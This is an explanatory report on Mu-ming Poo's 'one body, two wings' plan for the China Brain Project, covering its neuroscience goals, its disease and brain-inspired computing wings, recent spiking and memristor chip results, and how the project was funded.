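# Mu-ming Poo's "one body, two wings" framework for the China Brain Project

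## What is the "one body, two wings" plan, and how did it take shape?

The China Brain Project is China's national programme of brain research. Scientists and officials planned it in 2016 to run until 2030, and the government began funding it in 2021. Its official Chinese name means "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research". The planners call the design "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on the neural circuits that underlie cognition, from perception, memory and decision-making to language and self-awareness. The disease wing is research on the early diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders. The intelligence wing is research on brain-inspired computing, chips and robots.

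The main account of the plan in English is *China Brain Project: Basic Neuroscience, Brain Diseases, and Brain-Inspired Computing*, which the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo and five co-authors published in *Neuron* in November 2016. Three of the six, Poo, Xu and Tan, had published an earlier account in Chinese in July 2016. That paper, *Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence Technology*, gives a timetable and much of the reasoning behind the plan.

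Poo is best known for work on synaptic plasticity, the way synapses (the connections between neurons) grow stronger or weaker with use. He was born in Nanjing and grew up in Taiwan. After earning a doctorate in biophysics from Johns Hopkins University in 1974, he taught for almost four decades at American universities, including Yale, Columbia and Berkeley. In 1999 he also became the founding director of the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

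Three of the co-authors, Jiu-lin Du, Nancy Ip and Zhi-Qi Xiong, are neuroscientists. The other two came from artificial intelligence. Bo Xu directed the Academy's Institute of Automation and worked on natural language processing and brain-inspired models. Tieniu Tan, the second corresponding author, specialized in computer vision and was a vice president of the Academy. The intelligence wing therefore had senior advocates among the authors.

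Most of the group already worked together. In August 2014 the Academy set up a centre for brain science under Poo, and in 2015 it added intelligence technology to the centre's remit. By mid-2016 the centre had five research departments, according to the organisation chart that Poo, Xu and Tan published. Poo headed the department for cognition, Xiong brain disease, Du new research techniques and Xu brain-inspired devices. The centre was in effect a small version of the national plan. It also expected to take on parts of national projects, so the people who described the plan to the world had an institutional stake in it.

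### Planning up to November 2016

The Chinese government's long-term science plan for 2006–2020 had already named brain science and cognition as one of eight frontier questions in basic research. Poo, Xu and Tan estimate that, up to 2016, China spent about 1.4 billion yuan on brain research through its main state technology programmes and nearly 2 billion through the National Natural Science Foundation. They found that this research lacked an overall plan.

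Public work on a Chinese brain programme started in March 2014, when a Xiangshan Science Conference, one of a series of meetings on research strategy, discussed the programme's goals and feasibility, according to the news site Zhejiang Online (2016). The science ministry and the natural science foundation then held more than ten strategy meetings in two years, by Poo, Xu and Tan's count. The scientists reached a preliminary agreement in 2015, and Yicai Global's *China's 'Brain Project' to Be Unveiled by Year-End* traces the "one body, two wings" label to it. The wording still varied for a while. In an interview for the Society for Neuroscience's *The China Brain Project and Chinese Neuroscience Funding*, Poo described a "central pillar" with two "arms".

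The plan's content changed less than the metaphor used to describe it. In *China Brain Project and non human primate research*, the abstract of a talk posted in May 2016, Poo (2016) described a consensus that the project should centre on the neural basis of cognition and also give substantial resources to the two applied fields. The planners chose this even though a programme aimed only at Alzheimer's disease, or only at computing, would have been easier to explain to a finance ministry.

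There was less agreement on how much the project should cover. Xiongli Yang, a neuroscientist at Fudan University, warned in the Zhejiang Online report that China could lose its way in the international competition unless it built on its own strengths, and asked the planners to consider how brain science would be sustained in the long run. Poo agreed in principle that China should pursue some things and not others. Yet he and his co-authors also presented the plan's breadth as a virtue, since it covered more than the American, European or Japanese projects. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a plan that includes cognition, several of the largest groups of brain disease and a new generation of computers leaves out little.

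The project received political approval on 16 March 2016, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the outline of the 13th Five-Year Plan. *China's Latest Five-Year Plan To Focus On Innovation*, an article in Asian Scientist, lists brain research second among the plan's priority science projects, after quantum communications and computing. The English text of *The 13th Five-Year Plan* also includes "the brain and cognition" among the fields of basic research to strengthen, alongside the evolution of the universe and the origin of life.

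In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a more detailed plan for science, the *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016). It lists brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among six new "major science and technology projects" with a horizon of 2030. The one-sentence entry gives no budget. (The English translation describes computing and machine intelligence as "two ways to diagnose and treat major brain diseases", which is probably a mistake for the two wings.) Shanghai had already launched a municipal brain programme in March 2015. When the *Neuron* paper appeared in November 2016, the project had a name, a design and a place in national policy, but no published budget.

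### The body: circuits at the mesoscopic level

In the *Neuron* scheme, the body supplies inputs to both wings and receives feedback from them. One such input is knowledge of the circuits that brain stimulation targets. Doctors already treat some disorders with magnetic pulses or weak currents applied through the skull, or with electrodes deep in the brain, but with limited precision, and Poo, Xu and Tan expect improvements to depend on new knowledge of these circuits. Feedback can come from the same laboratories, because researchers can also use a monkey bred as a model of a brain disease to study how the healthy circuit works.

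The authors' case for basic research starts from a gap in knowledge between the brain's largest and smallest scales. Brain imaging and a century and a half of anatomy have shown which regions take part in language, movement or vision. Researchers also understand quite well how a single neuron fires and passes a signal to the next one across a synapse. Poo (2019), in *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain research"), drew the same contrast in a public talk, saying that single cells are fairly well understood but networks are not.

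The gap lies between the two, at the mesoscopic level, where identified types of neuron form circuits. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow, cannot resolve these circuits. Poo, Xu and Tan give its resolution as centimetres and seconds, whereas a circuit has to be observed at micrometres and milliseconds. A region that lights up in a scan contains many kinds of neuron, some of which excite their neighbours while others inhibit them, and the scan shows only their combined effect.

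The proposed way into the gap has four steps.

1. Researchers sort neurons by gene expression. They read the RNA in single cells, which reveals the genes that each cell is using, and group cells with similar profiles. In mice this had already turned up subtypes that nobody had described.
2. They map the connections of each group. A molecule that only one group produces serves as a tag, and with the tag researchers can trace where those neurons get their input and where they send their output.
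3. They define the cell type from both kinds of evidence. For Poo, Xu and Tan the best definition is by connection and function: neurons of one type take input from the same neurons and send output to the same neurons in the same regions. Gene expression alone would not settle this, since cells with similar profiles may be wired differently.
4. They monitor the neurons while the animal does something, such as remember or choose, and then perturb them. With optogenetics, for instance, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off.

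The last step contributes most to the explanation because it tests for causation. If a group of neurons is active whenever a mouse makes a decision, the activity may cause the decision, follow from it, or merely accompany it. If the decision changes when researchers silence the group, the group plays some causal part.

Applied to a whole brain, the procedure would yield an atlas of cell types, a map of connections (a connectome) and a map of activity. Poo, Xu and Tan estimate that, with the technology of 2016, mapping the cell types and connections would take at least 10 to 15 years for a mouse and 20 to 30 years or more for a monkey such as the macaque. The project was to last 15 years, so by these estimates it would end with a mouse map at best and a macaque map perhaps half done, unless the tools improved a great deal. The planners hoped for such improvement, and noted that the pace of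 the human genome project had depended heavily on new technology and investment. They also noted that neuroscientists had worked out a good deal about particular circuits without a complete map, so the body could produce useful results along the way.

### Why monkeys

A map of the mouse brain would not answer the plan's central question. Many animals perceive, learn, feel fear and pay attention, and Poo, Xu and Tan accept fruit flies, zebrafish and mice for studying these functions. But according to the *Neuron* paper, higher functions such as empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what another individual believes or wants) are likely to be found only in primates. If so, studying mice cannot uncover the circuits responsible, and research needs non-human primates, which in this project are mainly macaques and marmosets. The paper's Chinese forerunner is also cautious, saying only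 that primates may be necessary.

China also had practical advantages in macaque research. It had large numbers of the animals and many scientists willing to work with them, at a time when, as Poo told Scientific American in *One of the Brains behind the China Brain Project*, such research was becoming harder in the United States and Europe. In January 2016, researchers at his institute reported macaques that carried the human gene *MECP2* and showed some behaviour resembling autism: repetitive movements, more anxiety and less normal contact with other monkeys. They had also bred a second generation in about two and a half years, instead of the usual five.

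Poo acknowledged a serious technical problem with gene editing in monkeys. It did not change every cell, so a single animal had a mix of edited and unedited cells. Researchers can breed this out of mice within a few generations, but monkeys reproduce too slowly. In 2016, Poo expected better editing methods to solve the problem soon, and a good part of the plan for monkey models of disease depended on this.

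The *Neuron* paper included a commitment that the expanded primate research would meet ethical standards for the treatment of the animals. This commitment was needed because the more a macaque's social and emotional life resembles a human's, the better the animal serves as a model and the harder it is to justify making it ill.

### The disease wing

The authors estimate that brain disorders affect about one-fifth of China's population. Wang and colleagues (2019), in their work on the project's ethics, repeat the estimate and give the population as more than 1.3 billion, which implies at least 260 million people. The separate counts in the July 2016 forerunner are much smaller: more than 30 million people with depression, more than 6 million with Alzheimer's disease and other dementia, and between one and ten million affected by autism. These add up to well under 100 million, so most of the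 one-fifth must have other conditions, and presumably many of the cases are mild.

The planners chose their target diseases by stage of life: autism and intellectual disability in childhood, depression and addiction in middle life, and degenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's in old age. Scientists did not understand the causes of any of them, and treatments were poor. Poo told Scientific American that drug development for brain diseases had been "largely a failure" and that psychiatrists still relied on drugs from the 1950s. He thought the best hope was to catch a disease early and then delay or prevent it.

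Early diagnosis requires something to measure. Doctors can measure blood pressure and cholesterol, but psychiatrists and neurologists mostly rely on symptoms, which appear late. The plan was to look for warning signs in genes, blood, spinal fluid, brain scans and tests of brain function. The tests are the most concrete part. Poo described 10 to 15 lead researchers, each spending perhaps a tenth or a fifth of their time designing a five-minute test of one function, such as working memory or attention. Patients would get a set of scores instead of a label like schizophrenia, and Poo thought this would also reduce the stigma that keeps people away from psychiatrists. He hoped to get Shanghai hospitals to add the tests to routine check-ups.

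A low score is useful as a warning only if it predicts disease, and to find out, researchers must test many healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill. Poo expected to need 10 to 15 years of data, so a validated test would arrive around the end of the project. Possible treatments were also at an early stage. His team was interested in video games designed to train memory, but was still looking for solid evidence that they work.

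China's large patient population is supposed to help here because large cohorts, meaning groups of patients whom researchers follow over time, make it possible to detect weak signals and study rare conditions. The Shanghai Mental Health Center had continuous records on about 100,000 patients, but Poo complained that such data were poorly standardised. If hospitals diagnose and record in different ways, pooling their records also adds noise. The planners therefore wanted common standards for collecting data, and in May 2016 ten Chinese medical schools formed a network of brain tissue banks that could share material, according to Zhejiang Online.

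The *Neuron* paper also proposed screening traditional Chinese medicine for drugs against brain disorders, while acknowledging weaknesses in the evidence for these remedies. Long use is a reason to test a remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. Many of the remedies are also mixtures, so a screen has to identify the active compound, which then has to pass the same controlled trials as any other drug. The proposal is reasonable as a way to find drug candidates in a field that was short of them.

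### Applications before understanding

If the body is meant to support the wings but needs decades of work, it is unclear why the plan should fund the wings now. Poo, Xu and Tan themselves write that fully understanding brain diseases depends on working out the neural basis of cognition.

In 2016 Poo said, "We cannot wait until we understand how the brain works." He told Scientific American that it would take 20 years to work out the circuitry of the rodent brain and perhaps 30 or 40 for the human one. He also told the Society for Neuroscience that China's medical system could not bear the burden of an ageing population without effective means of preventing Alzheimer's disease within two decades. By these estimates, patients would need treatments before the human circuitry was understood. He held the same position in 2018, when Xinhua's *China Catching up in Neuroscience Research* quoted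 him as calling brain disorders and brain-inspired AI "a high priority, rather than a remote goal".

Urgency does not show that early applications will succeed. To show that they can, the *Neuron* paper uses the example of a marker for Alzheimer's disease. If researchers find a substance or a pattern in a scan that reliably appears before the symptoms do, doctors can use it to identify people at risk even if nobody knows how the disease damages the brain. The point is sound, and medicine has many useful tests of this kind, but it supports diagnosis better than treatment. A patient who learns of the disease ten years early benefits only if there is something to do about it, and a treatment that works by more than luck probably requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which the body of the project was set up to find.

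## What was AI supposed to gain from brain science, and has it?

The argument for the intelligence wing starts by comparing the AI of 2016 with the human brain. A program that had learned to play Go could do nothing else, and learning another task usually meant starting over. Image recognition needed large sets of hand-labelled pictures, and the systems used a lot of electricity. The brain does better in all these respects. The *Neuron* paper treats it as the only known general intelligence and concludes that AI should learn from it.

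The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with little energy. But engineers may not have to copy the brain to achieve it, and it is hard to tell which of the brain's features produce general intelligence and which exist only because it is made of living cells. How much AI could gain from brain science therefore depends a good deal on which features the planners chose.

### What the planners wanted to borrow

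The plan was to borrow at three levels: the brain's structure, its mechanisms and its behaviour.

The main mechanism is the spike. In most artificial networks, each unit passes a number such as 0.73 to the next layer. Most neurons in the brain send brief pulses instead and are silent in between. A common simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running total *v* of its input:

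v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − V·s(t) + x(t+1)

Here *x* is the new input, λ is the share of the total that survives each step, and *V* is the threshold. The term *s* is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 per step, the total rises from 0.40 to 0.76 and then 1.08. The neuron fires, and the total drops to 0.38 at the next step. When the neuron is silent, the neurons further along have nothing to compute, which saves energy if the hardware can stay idle until a spike arrives.

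A second mechanism is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule that Poo helped to establish: in 1998 he and Guo-qiang Bi measured it in cultured rat neurons. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. With Δt as the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, a standard form of the rule is:

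Δw = A·exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A·exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Suppose A is 0.01 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the connection's weight rises by about 0.006, and if it fires 10 milliseconds after, the weight falls by the same amount. With a gap of 60 milliseconds, the weight changes by only 0.0005.

The timing rule needs no labels and uses only information available at the synapse, so a network could keep learning while in use. Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all current AI, instead calculates an error at the output and sends corrections back through every layer. But the timing rule strengthens any regular sequence of firing, useful or not, so something else has to specify the task.

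At the level of structure, the main idea was to compute in memory. Ordinary computers constantly move data between memory and processor, which takes time and energy, whereas a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it. Engineers can imitate this with a grid of memristors, resistors that keep whatever conductance they are set to. Each conductance represents a weight. A voltage across a memristor produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up. For example, two memristors in a column with conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 produce a total current of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The grid computes this weighted sum without fetching the weights, but such analogue devices are imprecise.

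The planners set a milestone of building a robot with behaviour equivalent to empathy and theory of mind. The project's "body" was to look for the neural circuits behind the same two abilities in monkeys.

### The targets of 2021

The funding guideline *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* ("2021 application guideline for the major project on brain science and brain-inspired research") lists ten directions for the intelligence wing. Four concern brain-computer interfaces and related devices for stimulating the brain. The other six deal with computing. (TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second.)

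| Direction | Subject | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Neuromorphic chip made of memristors or similar devices | At least 100 million devices per chip, each with at least 4 bits of precision; at least 500 TOPS at peak and 50 TOPS per watt; learning on the chip |
| 33 | Chip design for learning during use | At least 32 megabytes of synaptic weights; three typical learning tasks with spiking networks |
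| 34 | Spiking networks that learn by plasticity | At most 2% worse than conventional networks on at least two kinds of task, with a clear power advantage; at least three cognitive tasks in one model; about a million spiking neurons |
| 35 | Reinforcement learning for brain-inspired chips | Transfer to new tasks from at most 20 examples; results more than 5% above the best academic algorithm |
| 36 | Autonomous unmanned systems | Battery-powered control by a brain-inspired chip; a group of machines that cooperate and compete |
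| 37 | Hearing in noisy surroundings | At least 100 kinds of sound; at least 1,000 times the energy efficiency of commercial general-purpose chips |

Direction 32 describes demanding but fairly ordinary engineering. A chip that just met both speed targets would draw 10 watts at full load, about half as much as a brain.

Direction 34 is closer to the scientific idea. It calls for a spiking network that uses a biologically plausible learning method to match the accuracy of convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s) trained by backpropagation, while using less power. The target is otherwise loose, since applicants could choose the tasks and the guideline doesn't specify how much less power the network must use. Matching accuracy is also a narrower goal than the 2016 argument was for, which was a more general kind of intelligence. Directions 34 and 35 keep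 some of that ambition by including several tasks in one model and transfer from a few examples. None of the ten directions includes the robot with empathy.

The guideline also required some areas of basic research to contribute to AI. Projects on the evolution of language were to produce three to five brain-inspired models that combine meaning and grammar, and projects on the brain's maps of space were to improve the navigation of artificial agents. These are the guideline's most direct attempts to turn findings about brain circuits into algorithms.

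### The premises in late 2026

The claim that AI transfers little between tasks is out of date. One general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions.

The need for labelled data has also become much less of a constraint. Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the right answer is already in the text. People still write examples and rate answers at later stages, but most of the learning happens before that.

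The models still need far more data than people do. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Someone who heard 150 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would hear about 6 billion words, roughly one two-thousandth as much.

Another of Poo's complaints still largely applies. In a seminar report by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017), he contrasted the brain, which rebuilds its network over decades, with AI, whose learning structure he called static. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in their input, but their weights usually stay fixed once training ends.

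None of this progress came from copying a cortical circuit. The leading models are based on the transformer, a 2017 design whose central operation, attention, is a weighted average over the preceding text. So general-purpose AI did not require detailed imitation of the brain, though such imitation might still make AI cheaper or help it learn faster.

Defenders of the plan can reply that deep learning itself came partly from neuroscience. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, describe a long shared history and regret that exchange between the fields had become less common. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* traces attention in neural networks to human attention. It also traces dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to the randomness of neural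 activity. Poo made the same argument when he told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2018) that a few basic concepts from neuroscience had "greatly empowered machine learning".

Neuroscience did influence AI, but that history supports a weaker conclusion than the plan needs. AI researchers took broad ideas from neuroscience and changed them freely to suit computers. None of these examples required a map of cell types and their connections. A recent finding about brain circuits that improved a leading model would support the plan better, but the examples above all come from older, more general knowledge.

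### The energy argument

The energy argument is still in use. In *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* ("Brain-inspired intelligence could enter ordinary homes within five years"), 冀 (2026) quotes Zhang Xu, president of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, as saying that the brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same size needs 8 megawatts. Zhang, who has also helped set up companies in the field, expects brain-inspired personal computers in ordinary homes within five years.

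The 400,000-to-one ratio compares power, not energy per task. One AI system can serve many people at once, and if an 8-megawatt system did the work of 400,000 people, it would use no more energy than their brains. It is also unclear what "the same size" means, since an artificial unit is much simpler than a neuron. A fair comparison would measure the energy each needs to finish the same task to the same standard, including a share of the energy spent on training.

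Even if the brain does better in that comparison, engineers need to know why. It may be because neurons are silent most of the time, because memory and computation are in the same place, or because neurons work with low precision. Conventional AI already uses some of these methods. Many large models activate only part of the network for each token, and many chips calculate with 8-bit numbers. The specific contribution of spikes is any saving beyond what these methods already provide.

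### SpikingBrain

The best test so far comes from a group at the Institute of Automation led by Bo Xu, a co-author of the *Neuron* paper, and Guoqi Li. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any token. The paper does not list the China Brain Project among its grants, so its link to the plan is through the plan's ideas and Xu's involvement in both.

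The group did not train the models from scratch. They converted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, in three steps:

1. They replaced its attention. In a normal transformer every token attends to all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In the 7B model, half of the layers look back only about 4,000 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which compresses everything earlier into a table of fixed size.
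2. They trained the converted model on about 150 billion further tokens, using hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) from the Chinese company MetaX.
3. They turned the numbers that pass between layers into counts of spikes. The threshold is the average size of the numbers divided by a constant, which they set at 3. If the average is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and a value of 1.0 becomes five spikes.

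The paper likens linear attention to human memory, which also uses a compressed, constantly updated state. The analogy is loose, and other developers use similar designs without modelling them on the brain.

The group also simplified the spikes by removing the leak from the neuron model and reducing time to a single step, which leaves only rounding to a whole number. Suitable hardware can convert that number into pulses. The group trained with backpropagation throughout and did not use timing-dependent plasticity.

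On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the 7B model scored 65.8, level with Llama 3.1 8B (65.7) and ahead of Mistral 7B (62.6), but well below its parent model (74.2). The 76B model scored 73.6, slightly below its much smaller parent, which scored 75.3 in that round of tests. These scores are from before the conversion to spikes, which reduced performance by about another 2% on average. Pan and colleagues emphasise that they used less than 2% of the usual training data. That figure covers only the conversion from Qwen2.5, and the models also retained what Qwen2.5 had learned from its 18 trillion tokens.

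The speed gains are large for long texts. Given a million tokens, the 7B model produced its first token in 1.05 seconds, while Qwen2.5 took 27.9 seconds on the same number of Nvidia H100 processors. The widely quoted speedup of more than 100 times at 4 million tokens is an extrapolation, because the group could not run Qwen2.5 at that length.

Spikes did not contribute to this speedup. In an experiment with a smaller model, the group added each component separately. The new attention cut the time to the first token from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds for an input of 128,000 tokens, and spikes left it unchanged. The new attention also caused most of the loss in quality. In a related test, the group hid a piece of information in a text of 8,000 tokens. The original design found it 98% of the time, compared with 44% for the hybrid.

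Spikes might save energy, but the group calculated the saving rather than measuring it, using published figures for older, 45-nanometre chips. On those chips, a multiplication and an addition together use 1.5 picojoules with 16-bit numbers and 0.23 with 8-bit ones. A spike needs only an addition, which uses 0.03 picojoules, and the model fires 1.13 spikes per value on average, so each value takes 0.034 picojoules. This is a saving of 97.7% against 16-bit arithmetic and 85.2% against 8-bit. The 8-bit comparison is the relevant one, since ordinary chips can also use 8-bit numbers.

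The estimate is close to what direction 32 requires. At 50 TOPS per watt, an operation uses 0.02 picojoules, and a multiplication and addition together use 0.04. But the estimate assumes ideal hardware. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch weights for silent neurons anyway, and that the circuits that detect and route spikes also need power.

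A later study from the same group gives some idea of how much these complications matter. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model and simulated the hardware. Compared with an 8-bit design, spikes reduced power by 46.5% to 48.1%, depending on clock speed, and chip area by 70.6%, with a performance loss of only 0.69%. The two studies use different models and count different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A power saving of nearly half is useful, though it is much less than 85% and is still only simulated.

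By the 2% standard of direction 34, the loss from adding spikes is now small. But SpikingBrain doesn't meet the full target, which also requires a biologically plausible way of learning. Its success suggests that spikes can work as a number format for efficient chips, though it is weak evidence about whether a network that learns as the brain does would perform well.

### The Peking University chip

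Computing in memory has a stronger recent result. In July 2026 a team under Yang Yuchao at Peking University, with colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) in *Science*. Press reports focused on the chip's speed relative to a GPU, as in Chik (2026), *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*.

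The chip runs neural dynamical systems, in which a neural network calculates how fast something is changing and a solver adds up the changes step by step. Steps that are too big make the result wrong, and steps that are too small make the calculation take too long. A conventional processor tries a step, checks the error and tries again, moving data back and forth each time. 刁 (2026) explains in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* ("First millisecond neural-dynamics chip, up to 478.18 times faster than a GPU") that the team avoided this by using a flaw in the memristors: their conductance drifts after programming, but predictably within a certain period. The team encoded the step size in the conductance and used the drift to search for the right size.

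One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The chip was 4 to 36 times faster than the best specialised hardware for such systems and used 12 to 25 times less power. It was also 50 to 478 times faster than the Nvidia A100, but that comparison is narrower than the headlines suggest. The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the cortex from medical images, the figures combine hardware measurements with simulations, and the A100 dates from 2020. GPUs work best when doing many calculations in parallel, so they are poorly suited to a solver that has to finish one step before starting the next. The result is not evidence of how fast language models would run on the chip.

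Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes a still larger claim, but its comparisons were with other chips, not with a brain. The chip supports the planners' idea that storing and computing in one place saves time and power. However, it is not the general-purpose chip of direction 32, and its array of 0.28 square millimetres is probably too small for 100 million devices. The drift technique also comes from the physics of the material, not from a discovery about neural circuits.

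### Poo's later views

Poo has kept to the view that AI should borrow from the brain, and has become more specific about what. In the abstract of a talk posted in December 2025, Poo names five features:

- **Different types of neuron.** Most artificial networks use one or a few kinds of unit, whereas the brain has many.
- **Selective feedback and sideways links.** In the brain, later stages of processing influence earlier ones, and neurons at the same stage influence each other.
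- **Wiring that changes with activity.** Connections would form and disappear with use, instead of only changing in strength.
- **Consolidation and erasure of memories.** A system would keep what matters and forget the rest.
- **Modular organisation.** Different parts of the network would specialise.

He considers spiking networks a natural framework for all five. But an engineer could build any of them without spikes, and modularity already has a rough counterpart in models like SpikingBrain-76B, which send each token to one of several specialised sub-networks. The features that concern wiring and memory look more promising because current models are still bad at learning after training. The mesoscopic research in the framework's "body" could plausibly contribute here, since it studies how particular circuits store and lose information.

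The abstract also discusses safety. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *From Brain Science to Brain-Machine Intelligence Technology*, Poo had written about the technology's social effects, saying that few societies were prepared for the ethical issues and calling for international consensus. By December 2025 he was making the stronger claim that, as AI approaches human-level intelligence, methods based on neuroscience will be "essential" for detecting human-like behaviour and ensuring ethical alignment, meaning that AI systems act on acceptable values. He added that child development may offer lessons for educating AI systems to be safe and moral.

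The abstract gives no method, so the word "essential" is hard to judge. Neuroscientists do have experience working out what a network does by recording from its units and disturbing them. AI researchers can do the same to an artificial network with far better access, since they can read and change every unit. They may be able to use the logic of those experiments without any facts about the brain.

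Detecting human-like behaviour is a different problem from ensuring good values. A system can produce a comforting reply, or correctly state what another person believes, without caring about anyone. The 2016 robot milestone had the same weakness, because it required only behaviour equivalent to empathy. Neuroscience would help more if researchers found the circuits behind empathy and could then check whether an AI system contains anything that works in a similar way. That would require results from the "body" of the project, and even then a safe system might work quite differently.

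Children learn morality with the help of evolved dispositions, such as attachment to their parents and distress when others suffer. An AI system starts without these, so raising it like a child may not have the same effect.

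## How much money did the project get, and who decided where it went?

The *Neuron* paper gave no budget, and the government did not publish one for almost five years. In June 2016 Poo told Xinmin Evening News (2016) that the design was settled but the start date and the organisation were not. He said a research plan running to 2030 would turn out badly if it began in haste. By September 2017 he expected a launch at the end of that year. He told Yicai Global that investment would be comparable to that in the American brain programme, though the final amount had not been decided.

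In April 2018, Scientific American's *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center* (2018) reported that the China Brain Project had still not been formally announced after five years of discussion. Research centres were already preparing to claim a share of the money. Beijing had just set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research under the neuroscientists Rao Yi, of Peking University, and Luo Minmin. The city provided 180 million yuan for the first year. Luo expected the institute to need about 400 million yuan a year once it had 50 research groups. He hoped to get this from the national project, with a substantial amount still coming from the city. Shanghai was building a science park whose organisers wanted to support many more groups than Beijing. Poo was designing an international project to map brain connections.

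These ambitions were large relative to the project's eventual funding. Covering even half of the Beijing institute's running costs would have cost the national project 1 billion yuan over five years, a fifth of what it reportedly received for its first five-year period.

Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy at Duke University, called the China Brain Project "very contentious" in Science's *China bets big on brain research with massive cash infusion* (2022). He said people argued over how to choose projects, set priorities and allocate funds. The arguments went on until March 2021, when a new five-year plan again made brain science a priority.

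The research topics were probably not the main obstacle. A consultation draft of the 2020 funding guideline, *科技创新 2030—“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目 2020 年度项目申报指南* ("2020 application guideline for the major project on brain science and brain-inspired research"), had no budget, but it covered the same five areas as the final version of 2021. The final version kept all 39 of the draft's main directions in some form and added five, all in basic research: the formation of synapses, the sensing of mechanical force, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), social disorders, and an atlas of gene and protein activity in the human brain. It also lowered some targets. The draft called for three or four effective new Alzheimer's drugs from a single direction, which the final version cut to one or two, still a lot for five years' work.

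The science ministry published the final guideline in September 2021 and accepted applications from 9 October to 8 November. Poo told *Science* that money started to flow in December.

### Three totals

Published figures for the project's budget range from about 3 billion to 100 billion yuan. The two smaller figures are compatible because they cover different things.

The best-documented figure is the 3.148 billion yuan in the 2021 guideline, the government's estimate of what it would spend on that one call for proposals, whose projects generally last five years. *China Brain Project*, an article by the psychiatrist Lin Lu, gives a figure of about 3.2 billion, which is evidently the same sum rounded up. The article describes it as the budget for 59 projects, but 59 is the number of research directions, and many of these were to support more than one project. The sum nearly matched Poo, Xu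 and Tan's estimate of what China's main state programmes had spent on brain research in all the years up to 2016.

Science put the project's funding at 5 billion yuan ($746 million) under the five-year plan that began in 2021, with more expected under later plans. The article does not break the figure down, but it reports that the money was to go to 11 designated centres and about 50 research groups. The 1.85 billion yuan not covered by the guideline may therefore have been for the centres, later calls, or both.

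The largest figure, 100 billion yuan, comes from Chen's *Rare public row erupts over funding for US$16 billion China Brain Project* (2022) in the South China Morning Post. The article gives no source for the number, and its origin is unknown. It is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the first five-year period provided 5 billion, the second would have to provide 95 billion, 19 times as much, for the project to reach 100 billion by 2030. In 2017 Poo hoped for funding equal to the American programme's, but even that would have been only about 40 billion yuan, based on Yicai Global's figure of $6 billion for that programme. Unless a source turns up, the 100 billion figure is too poorly supported to use.

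### What the 2021 guideline paid for

The guideline is the first good test of the "one body, two wings" framework because it shows what the planners chose to fund. It divides the work into five areas instead of the framework's three. Child development and technology platforms have their own sections, although child development overlaps with both basic research and disease, and the platforms provide tools for all the areas.

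| Area | Directions | Main projects planned | Projects for young scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition (the body) | 22 | 31 | 33 |
| Brain disease | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Child and adolescent development | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Technology platforms | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Separate directions for young scientists | 15 | – | – |
| Total | 59 | 53 | 86 |

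Most directions were to support one main project, or two if the best applications were close in quality and took clearly different approaches. Nine directions, all in cognition, were to have two projects from the start. They include emotion, memory, attention and decision-making, consciousness, and the mapping of connections in small animals. As a result, cognition has 31 of the 53 main projects (58%), though only half of the 44 main directions. By this measure cognition, the "body" of the framework, is at the centre of the project, as the 2016 paper proposed.

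However, the number of projects in an area is a poor guide to its funding. The guideline gives no budget for any area, and projects can differ greatly in cost. Following thousands of patients for years, for example, is unlikely to cost the same as designing a new test of attention in mice. The 86 projects for young scientists could receive at most 5 million yuan each, or 430 million in total. That leaves at least 2.7 billion for the main projects, or about 51 million each on average.

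The number of directions in an area can also be a poor guide to its share of projects. Nine of the 15 separate directions for young scientists concern children and adolescents, with subjects from anxiety to video-game addiction, but that area was to receive only 8 of the 86 young scientists' projects.

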